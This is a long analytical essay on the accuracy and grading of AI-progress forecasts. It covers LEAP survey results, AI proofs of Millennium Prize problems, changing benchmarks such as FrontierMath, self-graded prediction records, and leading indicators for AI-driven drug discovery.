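| Test | Superforecasters | Domain experts | Shift in the odds towards the experts |
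|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% | 2.3 |
| MMLU | 7.2% | 25% | 3.5 |
| QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% | 2.2 |
| Olympiad gold | 2.3% | 8.6% | 3.7 |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% | |

The last column divides the experts' probability by the superforecasters'. If the four results were independent, we could multiply the ratios and shift the odds towards the experts by a factor of about 65. But the same rapid improvement in language models produced all four, so they were not independent. If we treat them as one result, the factor would be nearer 3.7, the largest single ratio. Even then, someone who had trusted the two groups equally would be 79% in favour of the experts.

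The experts were more accurate than the superforecasters on AI progress, but the two groups were almost equally accurate over all 38 questions, and the experts' forecasts on climate technology were further off. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the median superforecaster had expected $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, compared with forecasts of 0.32 million from the superforecasters and 0.60 million from the experts. The experts expected faster change than the superforecasters in both fields, which made their forecasts more accurate on AI and less accurate on climate.

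Two simple rules, assuming no change and continuing the existing trend, each beat the typical participant. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy a lot, but there was no good evidence that the median beat the trend rule. The rules had an advantage because many questions were about slow-moving quantities or unlikely events that did not happen. Still, a forecaster who departs from a measured trend in AI should have a specific reason.

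The correlations between forecasters' accuracy on short-term questions and their beliefs about the risks to humanity by 2100 were all close to zero. The organisers had hoped that short-term accuracy would show whose long-term forecasts to trust, but these results don't let us use it to judge AGI forecasts. However, 38 questions over three years may be too few to reveal a weak correlation.

The next large batch of answers is due in 2030. One question is whether Nick Bostrom, the philosopher who wrote *Superintelligence*, will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%. A yes would multiply the odds in favour of the experts by nine, while a no would multiply the odds in favour of the superforecasters by only 1.09.

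### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

In June 2025 the institute started the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), the survey that supplied the forecasts of AI drug sales. The institute questions the same people repeatedly to track how each person's views change. The first three surveys included 339 experts (76 computer scientists, 76 people from the AI industry, 68 economists and 119 specialists in AI policy), 60 superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the public.

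People who agree to join such a panel may differ from those who decline. Murphy and colleagues found that 28% of respondents had ties to effective altruism, a movement that takes the risks of advanced AI seriously, compared with 14% of invitees. Staff of leading AI laboratories made up 8% of respondents and 18% of invitees. The organisers adjusted the weights to correct for both differences, and the results barely changed.

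Forecasts differed little between types of expert, even though economists have a reputation for doubting AI and industry staff for believing in it. Only 32 of 408 comparisons between types showed a statistically significant difference, and chance alone would produce about 20.

Some of LEAP's questions are settled by published figures, such as the US drug regulator's list of approvals. Where a judgement is needed, outside specialists may vote. A few questions ask what the panel will say in a later year, and the institute will settle those by surveying the panel again. Others have no right answer, so the institute gives prizes for the best explanations. For questions with an answer, it pays more for accurate forecasts, using scoring rules that reward honesty.

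Dan Mayland, a professional superforecaster who also works on LEAP, explained how he forecast driverless cars' share of US ride-hailing trips in the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*. The share was 0.27% in late 2024, and he assumed it would roughly double every year, reaching 2.2% in 2027 and 17.3% in 2030. The median expert expected 7.3% in 2027. The 2027 result will be a useful check because here the experts predicted faster growth than the trend implies.

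#### The 23% that was not a probability

In November 2025 the institute reported that the average expert saw a 23% chance of "rapid" AI progress by the end of 2030 and a 28% chance of "slow" progress. In the rapid scenario, AI can outperform any freelance software engineer, write a novel good enough for a Pulitzer Prize and do years of research in days, weeks or months.

The survey asked what percentage of LEAP panellists would choose each scenario in 2030 as the best match for what had happened, not how likely each scenario was. Readers of *Introducing LEAP*, the announcement on the Effective Altruism Forum, pointed out the mistake of treating the answers as probabilities. One of them compared it to an election forecast, in which a candidate expected to win 55% of the vote might have a 70% or 90% chance of winning.

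Suppose one panellist thinks there is a 20% chance of rapid progress, and expects 90% of the panel to choose "rapid" if it happens and 10% to choose it if it doesn't. This panellist's best estimate of the share who will choose "rapid" is 0.2 × 90% + 0.8 × 10% = 26%. Another panellist is certain that progress will be moderate but expects 26% of the panel to choose "rapid" by mistake. Both should write 26%, although only the first thinks rapid progress is possible.

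Under the first panellist's assumptions about the vote, an answer of 23% would imply only a 16% chance of rapid progress. But we don't know what the experts assumed, and some probably misread the question and gave their own probability. The institute corrected the wording to say that the average expert expects 23% of panellists to choose the rapid scenario, which is accurate but much less useful.

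The institute asked in this way because no official statistic measures whether progress was "rapid", and a later vote gives a result to score the forecasts against. A better design would also have asked each expert for their own probability.

#### Early results

Some of the panel's forecasts for 2030 are already out of date. In late 2025 the median expert predicted that the best score on the hard section of LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, would be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon after the survey closed, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*. One reader pointed out that the section had only 15 problems, so GPT-5.2 solved five. Earlier models, the reader added, had solved three between them. The improvement was therefore smaller than the score suggests, but the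 forecast was still far too low.

The panel also underestimated AI on FrontierMath. The median expert expected models to score 75% on its first three tiers by 2030, and only 23% expected at least 90%. By September 2026 a model had scored 97.6% on the harder fourth tier.

Early checks of this sort can show only that a forecast was too slow. An event forecast for 2030 might happen in 2026, but nobody can show that the forecast was too fast until 2030. The tournament's results are better evidence that forecasters underestimate AI, because their forecasts of test scores could have turned out too high or too low.

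### What the panel expected in 2026

The panel's most direct forecast of AGI comes from a survey between April 20 and May 11, 2026, which the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* describes. It defined AGI as a commercial AI system that meets two conditions:

- In every occupation that is not mainly physical, it can outperform a professional at the 90th percentile on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks.
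- Running it costs no more than five times as much as the equivalent human labour.

The median expert's date was 2050, and the median superforecaster's was 2047.

Those dates assume that AGI arrives this century. The panellists first gave the probability that, before 2100, more than half of the panel would agree that AGI exists. The median was 80% for both experts and superforecasters. They then gave dates on the assumption that this happens, and the experts put a 50% chance on AGI by 2050 and a 75% chance by 2065. Multiplying by 80% gives overall chances of 40% by 2050 and 60% by 2065, and interpolating between them puts the even chance in the late 2050s. This is approximate because it combines the medians of separate answers, but it shows that "experts expect AGI by 2050" overstates their confidence.

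This forecast also depends on a future vote, but it avoids the flaw in the 2025 question. More than half of the panel will either agree or not, so it makes sense to assign a probability.

The same survey asked how high the best 80% time horizon, the length of software task that AI completes four times out of five, would be by the end of the year. It was 1.5 hours when the survey opened. The median expert forecast 3.4 hours, the median superforecaster 3.5 and the median member of the public 3. On May 8, before the survey closed, METR added Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to its results at 3 hours and 6 minutes. That exceeded the public's forecast and nearly reached the other two, with more than seven months left in the year.

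The panel also forecast when the 80% horizon would reach eight hours. The median expert said 2030, the median superforecaster 2028 and the median member of the public 2037. Going from 3 hours 6 minutes to eight hours takes about 1.4 doublings. At one doubling every four months, the pace the AI 2027 team estimated in April, the horizon would reach eight hours by about the end of October 2026. At the older pace of one every seven months, it would get there in February 2027. All three median forecasts therefore imply that progress will slow.

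In mid-2025 and again in this survey, the panellists rated AI's likely impact by 2040 on a ten-level scale, on which electricity is a level 8 "technology of the century". Among those who answered both times, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. The superforecasters' average rose about twice as much, which makes sense because they were more sceptical to begin with.

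### The Riemann hypothesis as a test

In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million for solving each of seven mathematical problems, and by August 2025 only the Poincaré conjecture had been solved. That month, LEAP asked experts how likely AI was to solve, or substantially help solve, one of these Millennium Prize Problems. The median expert gave a 10% chance by the end of 2027, 20% by the end of 2030 and 60% by the end of 2040, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Wave 2* (2025). For 2040, a quarter of the experts gave 30% or less and another quarter gave 81% or more.

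Two of the six remaining Millennium Prize Problems were solved in the next 15 months. In September 2026, mathematicians at OpenAI used AI to show that the Navier-Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, can sometimes "blow up", as reported in Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026). Levent Alpöge and Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis in November.

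#### Why the forecasts were low

Many forecasters who gave low probabilities pointed out that mathematicians had solved only one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems in 25 years. At that rate, the chance that anyone would solve another was about 9% by the end of 2027 and 19% by the end of 2030. The median expert's forecasts for AI were 10% and 20%, so in effect the median expert expected AI to add very little to the historical rate through 2030.

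Others argued that these problems needed new concepts and that AI could only apply known techniques. One quoted the president of the Clay Institute, who said in June 2025 that AI was very far from having anything serious to say about these problems.

Forecasters who gave high probabilities often cited Hassabis. In January 2025 he said that DeepMind and a team of mathematicians were close to solving one of the problems, perhaps within 12 to 18 months. Later reports identified it as Navier-Stokes. OpenAI solved it about two months after that period ended, but Hassabis's remark was still a much better guide than the base rate. Mayland, who called the remark the biggest influence on his forecast, gave 40% for 2030 and 80% for 2040.

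#### Has the forecast come true?

The question resolves as yes only if the Clay Institute credibly reports that a solution has been found, either by AI or by people who testify that AI helped them substantially. Help counts as substantial if most of a panel of five mathematicians agree that the AI's part was "original, important, and likely could not have been produced without the AI".

We can know that the proof is correct without waiting for the Clay Mathematics Institute. *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Lean and Mathlib communities, 2026) reports that volunteers compared the theorem in Alpöge's code with an independently vetted statement of the hypothesis and ran the proof through several separate checking programs. The mathematician Michael Rubinstein repeated the work on university computers. He reported in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026)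 that all 175,187 files compiled and that the theorems relied only on Lean's three standard axioms.

The Clay Mathematics Institute's *Millennium Prize Problems Update* (2026), published on December 4, called the announcement a moment of "enormous historic significance". But the institute wants more than a correct proof, and it expects a long and difficult journey to "the required state of rigorous human understanding". Rubinstein's 265-page working guide to the proof shows that much work remains, because it reduces the hypothesis to thirteen statements that it does not prove. Alpöge released only the computer code because he had not yet mastered all the mathematics in it.

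Mayland based his forecast on Clay's rules, which require that a solution appear in a qualifying publication, that two years pass, and that mathematicians around the world generally accept it. The process took more than seven years for the Poincaré conjecture, so he gave only a 2% chance for the end of 2027. If LEAP's question requires Clay to complete this process, the answer for 2027 will be no, despite the two proofs, and the answer for 2030 can be yes only if one of them is published by the end of 2028.

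But the wording doesn't mention a prize. A generous grader could count Clay's December 4 statement as a credible report, since it refers to a proof that had been "found and formally verified". A stricter one would reply that Clay was describing what Alpöge had announced and had not yet accepted the proof. The forecasters seem to have understood the question in something closer to the stricter sense, since many of them cited the two-year rule.

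The test of substantial help should be easier to pass. Alpöge writes that he guided the work to the right setting by analogy with a simpler problem, and that Claude then outpaced him. He says he has little mastery of the kind of mathematics used in much of the proof. The five judges would also have to decide whether people could have found the AI's part without it. They can't know for certain, but nobody had found it in 167 years.

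The median expert's grade depends largely on which of the two readings is used. For 2027, a forecast of 10% has a Brier score of 0.81 if the proofs are enough and 0.01 if Clay has to accept one first. Mayland's forecast of 2% scores 0.96 or 0.0004. It was an excellent forecast of Clay's procedures, but we can infer little from it about how soon he expected a proof.

The median expert's forecast rises from 20% at the end of 2030 to 60% at the end of 2040, so by interpolation it reaches 50% in about mid-2038. If Clay takes two to seven years after a proof, that implies a proof between mid-2031 and mid-2036. The first proof came in September 2026, so the median forecast was about five to ten years too late, even with a generous allowance for Clay.

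This was a real failure, but it was in mathematics, which is one of the best subjects for AI because a computer can check a proof completely. The result is a reason to expect faster progress on other problems with checkable answers, but it is much weaker evidence about when AI will do every office job.

### Metaculus and the surveys of researchers

Metaculus, the public forecasting site with the 2023 Brier score of 0.207 on AI questions, did somewhat better on the Millennium problems. On its question *Will the next Millennium Prize Problem be solved by AI?* (isinlor, 2020), which 230 people answered, the crowd put the chance at 38% in November 2025. If the Navier-Stokes result counts, that forecast has a Brier score of 0.38, worse than the 0.25 for a forecast of 50%. A separate group of 61 forecasters expected someone to solve the next problem by about September 2031.

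Their forecast for the Riemann hypothesis was much worse, with a median date of December 2059, 33 years after the proof. Only 21 people had contributed to the forecast, so it is a poor measure of the whole site's accuracy.

Not every forecast on the site was too slow. Metaculus' *When will an AI system, operating independently, solve or determine the undecidability* (2024) requires an AI to work on its own and a peer-reviewed journal to publish the result. Seventeen forecasters gave a median date of December 2035, with a 26.5% chance before 2030. The Riemann proof doesn't meet this standard, because Alpöge guided Claude and no journal has published it. Two forecasts about AI and the same seven problems can therefore differ widely and both be reasonable.

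Surveys of AI researchers reach far more people than forecasting tournaments but give them less reason to be careful, since nobody scores their answers. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reports a survey of 2,778 researchers in autumn 2023. Sarma and colleagues discuss two medians from this survey, 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labour. The first date assumes that science continues without major disruption, and the researchers also gave a 10% chance of such machines by 2027.

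The 69-year gap is hard to defend. If unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people, they can also do every occupation, and the survey asked what would be feasible rather than what employers would adopt. The organisers randomly assign respondents different versions of a question to see how much the wording matters, as AI Impacts' *FAQ* explains. In this case the wording mattered more than anything that had happened in AI over the previous decade, so neither date deserves much confidence.

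The trend in the earlier date is more informative. Sarma and colleagues note that the median was 2061 in the survey published in 2018. Researchers answered that survey in 2016, so the median expected wait fell from 45 years to 24 in seven years. Sarma and colleagues leave open whether the researchers were responding to progress or drifting towards the common habit of predicting AGI in 15 to 25 years. ChatGPT was released between the two surveys, so the researchers were probably responding to events, but 24 years is also within the 15-to-25-year range.

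### Individual dates from late 2026

Well-known individuals gave much earlier dates in autumn 2026, but they were often forecasting something different:

| Forecaster | When they said it | What has to arrive | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shane Legg | November 2026 | "Minimal AGI" | 65% chance before 2028 |
| Demis Hassabis | October 2026 | AI with the full range of human cognitive abilities | Late 2028 to late 2029 |
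| Dwarkesh Patel | November 2026 | AI that matches the best experts in every field | By 2030 |
| Ege Erdil | November 2026 | Full automation | 2040 (median) |
| LEAP superforecasters | Spring 2026 | AGI as LEAP defines it | 2047 (median, if it arrives by 2100) |
| AI researchers | Autumn 2023 | Machines better and cheaper at every task | 2047 (median) |
| LEAP experts | Spring 2026 | AGI as LEAP defines it | 2050 (median, if it arrives by 2100) |

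Legg's figure comes from Digg's "Shane Legg gives 'Minimal AGI' before 2028 a 65% shot" (November 2026). He uses "minimal AGI" to mean AI that can do the kinds of thinking a typical person can. LEAP's definition is much stricter, requiring AI to beat a 90th-percentile professional in every office occupation at a reasonable price. An AI could meet Legg's definition years before it met LEAP's, so both forecasts could be right.

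Hassabis sets a higher standard for AGI than Legg does. He has proposed testing whether an AI trained only on what people knew in 1911 could derive general relativity, which very few people could do. In August 2025 he said AGI was five to ten years away. In October 2026 the Free Press Journal reported in "'It's Soon'" that he expected it within two to three years. His earliest date therefore moved from 2030 to 2028 and his latest from 2035 to 2029. The narrower range also makes the forecast bolder.

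Patel, a podcaster who interviews AI researchers, had thought earlier in the year that superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. In "The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development" (November 2026), Patel cited AI's rapid progress in mathematics as a major reason for now expecting it sooner. The LEAP panel gave its AGI dates in spring, before that progress, so its next dates may also be earlier. Erdil gave his 2040 forecast in the same November debate where he put the chance of an intelligence explosion before 2029 at 20%. He had already seen the mathematical results, so it is possible to accept them without accepting a date as early as Patel's.

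The panels have been too slow, but that is not in itself a reason to trust the individuals. *Introducing LEAP* also lists predictions that company leaders made before 2026. In December 2024 Elon Musk thought it increasingly likely that AI would exceed the intelligence of any single person by the end of 2025. That did not happen. Panels have made most of their errors on tests with checkable answers, while the boldest individuals have tended to be wrong about AI's general ability.

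Legg's forecast is the next to come due. He gave minimal AGI a 65% chance of arriving by the end of 2027. If a doubter had given it 10%, its arrival would shift the odds towards Legg by a factor of 6.5, and its failure to arrive would shift them towards the doubter by about 2.6. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis is little help in predicting the outcome, because a typical person cannot prove theorems. Tests of what people find easy are more relevant, such as Humanity's First Exam, where the best models still make mistakes when they have to be right every time.

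## How grading can mislead

Grading can make a forecaster look better or worse than they deserve even if every verdict is correct. This can happen when the forecast had no probability, when the test changed before the deadline, or when the grader chose which claims to count. Self-grading by forecasters and the involvement of companies with something to sell are further reasons for doubt, though there is less evidence of the harm they do.

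### Hit rates without probabilities

The State of AI Report (2026), an annual survey of the field, ends with about ten predictions for the next twelve months, which its team publicly grades a year later. Of the 69 predictions graded so far, 33 were hits, 13 were partly right and 23 were misses. The hit rate is 48%, or 57% if a partly right prediction counts as half a hit.

Neither figure measures skill, because the predictions came without probabilities. If a well-informed outsider would have given each of the 69 events a 20% chance, someone choosing such events blindly would get about 14 right, and the team's 33 would be an excellent record. If each event had a 50% chance, the blind chooser would get about 35 right, roughly the same as the team. At 70%, they would get about 48 right, and the team's record would be poor.

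The team says that a coin flip is the wrong comparison because most of its predictions are about unlikely events, such as the collapse of a particular acquisition. Many probably are, but the team published no probabilities beforehand, so nobody can say how much credit it deserves.

Comparisons between topics have the same flaw. In July 2026 the team scored itself at 75% on industry and 38% on both geopolitics and investment, and concluded that it was weaker at predicting dealmakers and governments. But particular deals and treaties may be less likely than product launches. Each of the two weaker topics also had only four predictions, so turning one miss into a hit would raise its score from 38% to 63%.

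Many of the missed predictions came true after their deadlines. A yes-or-no prediction with one deadline gets the same grade whether the event happens a year late or never. For example, in 2023 the team predicted that someone would spend more than $1 billion on training a single model. This had not happened a year later, so the team marked the prediction as a miss, but spending later reached that level.

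Forecasters can fix both problems by giving a probability for each of several dates, such as 25% within one year and 60% within three. They should also record the probability from a base rate or a prediction market at the time. A grader can then compare the forecaster's Brier score with the score for that base rate or market, and credit forecasters who beat the market on hard questions.

### Tests that change

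Fabricio Costa set out to forecast AI milestones from the public record of progress, and ended up writing an audit of why the record could not support it. Costa (2026), in *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*, wanted to relate the computing power used to train a system to what the system could do, as measured by METR's time horizons. That requires systems for which both numbers are public. Of the 62 in the sample, only seven qualified:

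| | Systems | Training compute public | 50% time horizon public | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closed | 27 | 8 | 26 | 7 |
| Open-weight | 35 | 35 | 0 | 0 |
| All | 62 | 43 | 26 | 7 |

The gaps are not random, because companies have stopped publishing the compute behind their best models. The sample has no compute figure for any closed model from 2026. A line fitted to the remaining seven points can't separate the effect of compute from that of better algorithms, data or testing methods. The AI 2027 team's newer model links time horizons to effective compute, so it depends on a relationship that outsiders can barely observe.

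The tests also change. When METR replaced the first version of its time-horizon test with a second, seven systems had results on both. Costa found that the gaps between them, counted in doublings, were about 1.2 times as large on the new version. At that ratio, systems that showed a doubling time of seven months on the old test would show one of about 5.8 months on the new one. Anyone who combines old and new results could mistake part of this difference for faster progress. The 95% confidence interval for the ratio runs from 1.02 to 1.39, so the effect may be tiny. Reliably detecting a 10% distortion would take about 31 systems tested on both versions.

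Different measurements may also share errors. Of the 71 measurements in the audit, 52 came from METR's programme, so a flaw in METR's tasks would affect most of the evidence.

#### FrontierMath's hardest tier

Tier 4 of FrontierMath went from nearly impossible to nearly useless as a measure in 14 months:

| Date | System | Score | Version of the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | o4-mini | 6.3% | Original |
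| Autumn 2025 | GPT-5 Pro | 13% | Original |
| Early 2026 | GPT-5.4 Pro | 38% | Original |
| June 2026 | GPT-5.4 Pro | 58.5% | Corrected |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 97.6% | Corrected |

The starting score comes from *FrontierMath benchmark shows AI struggling with advanced mathematics* (Wolf, 2025). The June score, reported by The Aggregate Digest (2026), is for the same model that had scored 38% earlier in the year, before Epoch AI revised the test. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, a review found errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems. Epoch corrected 12 of the 50 problems in Tier 4 and removed seven.

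If no model could get credit for those 19 faulty problems, a perfect model would have scored about 62% on the original test. GPT-5.4 Pro's 38% is about 61% of that maximum, close to the 58.5% it scored after the corrections. The same adjustment raises the July 2025 score from 6.3% to about 10%. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* records that Epoch also gave models ten times as much text to work with from November 2025. So a small part of the rise to 97.6% came from changes to the test, but most of it was real improvement by the models.

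The corrections make forecasts about the test hard to grade. In May 2026, traders in Manifold's prediction market *What will be the best FrontierMath Tier 4 score* put about a 4% chance on a best score of 90% or more by the end of the year. A score that high was probably impossible on the test as it stood then, but the market's rules allow for a new version "with comparable difficulty". If Astra's score counts, the forecast has a very poor Brier score of 0.92, but nobody can tell how much of the traders' error came from misjudging AI and how much from not expecting the corrections.

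Astra's score of 97.6% means it solved 40 of 41 problems. It also solved the last Tier 4 problem that no model had solved before, according to *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4* (henry, 2026). Even a far better model can solve at most one more problem, so a graph of the scores will now go flat, and a reader could wrongly conclude that progress had stopped.

Epoch's new test consists of 68 open problems that AI has to settle in the proof-checking language Lean. Adamczewski and Bloom (2026) tested five systems on it in *FrontierMath Erdős*. Astra scored 3% and the others scored zero. Astra is therefore near the top of the old test's scale and near the bottom of the new one's, so its two scores are little help in working out how the scales correspond. To connect two tests, evaluators need many systems of varied ability to take both before scores on the old one reach the maximum.

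#### The software around the model

The same model can also get very different scores on the same test. On ARC-AGI-3, a set of interactive puzzles, Astra scored 62.7% with the organisers' standard software and 99.9% with software adapted to OpenAI's system, according to EconoTimes. OpenAI advertised the higher figure. A forecast that an AI would score 90% on ARC-AGI-3 is therefore true or false depending on which software is used, and few forecasters would think to specify that.

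Models may also have seen the questions during training. Sarma and colleagues cite a study in which GPT-4 correctly guessed missing answer options from MMLU, the multiple-choice exam, 57% of the time. That is hard to explain unless some of the exam was in its training data.

Costa doesn't conclude that forecasting is impossible. A trend over calendar time can still be useful when compute is unknown, provided its author admits what it leaves out. Costa asks anyone who extrapolates a trend to a date to publish six things:

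1. The exact target, and which systems it covers.
2. The test and its version, with a rule for translating scores between versions.
3. The model, its tools, its computing budget and the method of scoring.
4. The systems for which both the input and the result are known, and an account of the missing ones.
5. Which measurements share a source, and who has repeated them independently.
6. A trial of the method on past data, designed in advance and scored with a proper scoring rule.

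Costa chose the sample of 62. Companies have much fuller private data, but an outsider who wants to check a forecast has only the public record.

### Which claims get graded

Investment, revenue and test scores are easy to grade, so they get graded first. Claims about who will control AI, or whether it will cause an intelligence explosion, remain ungraded for years. In the scorecard for Aschenbrenner's essay, the two predictions about inputs were on track, and the AGI date had no grade. Leaving out such claims can greatly change the total, as it did in an independent tracker's grades for AI 2027.

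Suppose a forecast makes eight concrete claims and two strategic ones, and seven of the concrete claims come true. A grader who counts only the claims that can be checked will report 88%. If the strategic claims make up half of the forecast's importance, only 44% of the forecast by weight has come true so far, and half is still unresolved. Graders should list and weight every claim before they look at the outcomes, then report the unresolved share alongside the score.

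Selection affects news about AI's abilities too. AI has recently solved several open problems, but Adamczewski and Bloom argue that these demonstrations "fall short of a systematic study of AI capabilities". They therefore gave every system the same problems and a budget of $300 for each. Astra solved two of the 68 problems, or 3%. By late October, people and AI systems together had solved 17 of the 68, or a quarter, since the test's launch, according to Epoch AI (2026). Both percentages are accurate, but only the lower one measures what one AI can do alone on a fixed budget.

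### Self-grading and commercial interest

Forecasters who grade themselves have a reason to be lenient, especially with partly right predictions. The State of AI Report's record includes 13 of these. Counting them all as misses gives a success rate of 48%, while counting them as hits gives 67%. Five of the ten predictions from 2025 were partly right, compared with eight of the 59 before them. That could mean the team has become more lenient, or that the year was unusually ambiguous.

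There is little evidence that forecasters grade their own predictions leniently. AI 2027 gave its own scenario a lower grade than a simple average of its results would have. Two outsiders could settle the matter for any forecaster by grading a random sample of the predictions without seeing the forecaster's verdicts. If the outsiders agree with each other more often than with the forecaster, the self-grading is biased.

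Commercial interest has affected measurements. Sarma and colleagues describe how Meta tuned a version of its Llama 4 Maverick model for conversation and entered it in a public ranking, but released a substantially different version to the public. They also cite research finding that outside evaluators often get much lower scores than developers report.

OpenAI paid for FrontierMath and had access to most of its problems, and the mathematicians who wrote them learned of this only when OpenAI announced a result. Many people reasonably suspected that the access would inflate OpenAI's scores. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reports scores on 48 Tier 4 problems, 28 of which OpenAI could see. GPT-5.4 Pro solved 25% of those 28 and 55% of the 20 that OpenAI could not see. This is the opposite of what cheating would produce, though the difference was not statistically significant.

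Commercial interest may also shift companies' forecasts of AGI, though this is only a suspicion. Amodei had a clear motive to be optimistic in a video made to sell shares. But in LEAP, people who work in the AI industry gave much the same forecasts as academics and economists. Executives face stronger incentives than their staff, so this result doesn't rule out bias in executives' forecasts. When a company has a commercial interest in its forecast, I would demand outside measurements and a written definition, but I would not move the forecast date by a fixed number of years.

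### Forecasts that change the outcome

A forecast can help cause the outcome it predicts. Sarma and colleagues give the example of Moore's Law, which began as Gordon Moore's observation about how quickly chips were improving. The American chip industry then used it as the baseline for its joint plans, and Moore called it "more or less a self-fulfilling prophecy", because any firm that fell behind the curve would lose to the others. Predictions that AGI will arrive soon could similarly speed its arrival by attracting money and talent, though nobody has measured the size of this effect.

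A warning could also prevent what it predicts. If AI 2027 persuades governments to slow AI down, its dates will be wrong because people took it seriously. There is no good evidence yet that this has happened, and the explanation is easy to misuse, because any forecaster who gets a date wrong can claim that the warning worked.

The remedy is to make separate forecasts with and without government intervention. Suppose a forecaster gives an event a 60% chance if governments don't intervene and a 20% chance if they do, and thinks there is an even chance that they will. The overall forecast is 0.5 × 60% + 0.5 × 20% = 40%. The forecaster must publish both separate forecasts and the chance of intervention, and say in advance what counts as intervening, such as a law that halts the largest training runs for six months. If nothing that counts happens, graders score the 60% forecast, and the forecaster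 can't blame a miss on a change in public mood.

### Leading indicators for biology

Forecasts about the end of disease need leading indicators, which are measurements that should change early if the forecast is right. Optimists and doubters predict different values for a good indicator within a few years, and little besides real progress could change it.

Cost per approved drug is the obvious measure for grading these predictions, and an important one. Jack Scannell and colleagues showed in *Diagnosing the decline in pharmaceutical R&D efficiency* (2012) that the number of new drugs per billion inflation-adjusted dollars of research had halved about every nine years since 1950. A lasting reversal of the trend on the scale Amodei expects would be hard to dismiss.

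The cost per approved drug is a poor early indicator because it could rise at first even if AI is helping. Suppose companies spend $300 billion a year and win 50 approvals, so each drug costs $6 billion. If AI gives them so many promising ideas that they raise spending to $400 billion, the cost per drug rises to $8 billion and stays there until the extra drugs finish their trials, perhaps a decade later. For most of that decade, a correct optimistic prediction would look wrong by this measure.

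How well laboratory models predict results in patients is a better indicator. Drug companies test molecules on cells, animals and computer models because they can't test thousands of them on people, and most Phase II failures happen because those models gave misleading results. Scannell and Jim Bosley calculated in *When Quality Beats Quantity* (2016) that raising the correlation between a model's results and patients' results by 0.1 can help as much as screening 10 or even 100 times as many molecules.

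A company could measure this by having its model rank drugs before their Phase II trials begin and giving the ranking to an outsider. If 13 of 40 drugs eventually pass, which is about the usual share, a useless model would on average put six or seven of the 13 in the top half of its ranking. It would put 11 or more there only about once in 350 tries. Doubters such as McCarty argue that biologists can't yet make this kind of prediction, so a success should change their minds, and the result would come years before any approval.

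| Indicator | When it should move if AI is speeding up biology | What else could move it |
|---|---|---|
| New drugs entering human trials | About 2028 | A rush of investment into copies of existing drugs |
| Accuracy of laboratory models | About 2030 | A choice of diseases that are easy to model |
| Phase II pass rate | About 2030 | Companies testing safer ideas |
| Cost per approved drug | Mid-2030s, possibly after rising | Looser rules for approval |

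Any indicator becomes less informative once people try to improve their score on it. A company could raise its Phase II pass rate by testing only drugs that act on proven targets, without getting any better at biology. Watching several indicators together makes this easier to spot, because the company's pass rate would rise while its models predicted new biology no better than before.

### Better practice

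Sarma and colleagues recommend frequent tournaments on AI events six to 24 months away, to give forecasters records that can be scored. They cite Jacob Steinhardt, who tracked forecasts of AI test scores from 2021 to 2023. Both AI experts and superforecasters underestimated progress, and one group of superforecasters still did so in the second year, after the machine learning researchers' forecasts had improved. Readers can use such records to judge whose short-range forecasts to trust, even if the records don't settle who is right about AGI.

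They also want independent teams to rebuild the influential models, vary the assumptions and look for the conditions under which they fail. This matters because one poorly researched input, Cotra's estimate of algorithmic progress, produced most of the error in her growth rate. They rate trends in computing power and investment as robust signals and specific AGI dates as weak ones.

Their own review shows why someone should check the graders' work too. It repeats Armstrong and Sotala's finding that experts predicted AI no better than anyone else, a decade after Grace traced that finding to a misread spreadsheet. Language models wrote most of the review's first draft, and the researchers checked every citation, but a citation can be accurate even when the cited result is wrong.

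### A question about superintelligence

A question about superintelligence has to turn "far better than the best people at nearly all intellectual work" into something that a stranger could resolve. Here is one attempt:

> By December 31, 2030, will a single AI system have won at least 36 of 40 fields in a contest against teams of leading human specialists?

These would be the resolution criteria:

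- **Fields.** By June 30, 2027, a testing body that takes no money from AI companies publishes a list of 40 fields of intellectual work, including mathematics, drug design, law, fiction and business strategy. It leaves out work that needs a body.
- **Tasks.** The body writes ten secret tasks for each field, plus spares. Each task should take a strong team about a month.
- **People.** Three leading specialists attempt each task together. They may use any software that was on sale in 2020, which rules out modern AI.
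- **The AI.** One fixed version of one system attempts all 400 tasks, with up to a month for each and no human help. Its developer may spend any amount on computing.
- **Judging.** Where a result can be checked directly, as with a proof or a working program, the check decides. Otherwise five specialists compare the two pieces of work without knowing which is the AI's. The AI wins a field if it wins at least nine of the ten tasks.
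- **Yes.** The question resolves yes if the AI finishes by the deadline and the body confirms 36 wins by June 30, 2031.
- **No.** It resolves no in every other case, including if no company enters a system or governments halt development.
- **Void.** It is void only if the body has not offered a complete contest by the deadline.
- **Changes.** If a task leaks, the body replaces it with a spare. It may not change the fields or the thresholds.

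The threshold for "far better" is nine tasks in ten, which a system exactly as good as the human teams would reach only about 1% of the time. The threshold for "nearly all" is 36 of 40 fields. Forecasters would give their own probability that the answer is yes, because LEAP had to correct its wording after presenting an expected share of votes as if it were a probability.

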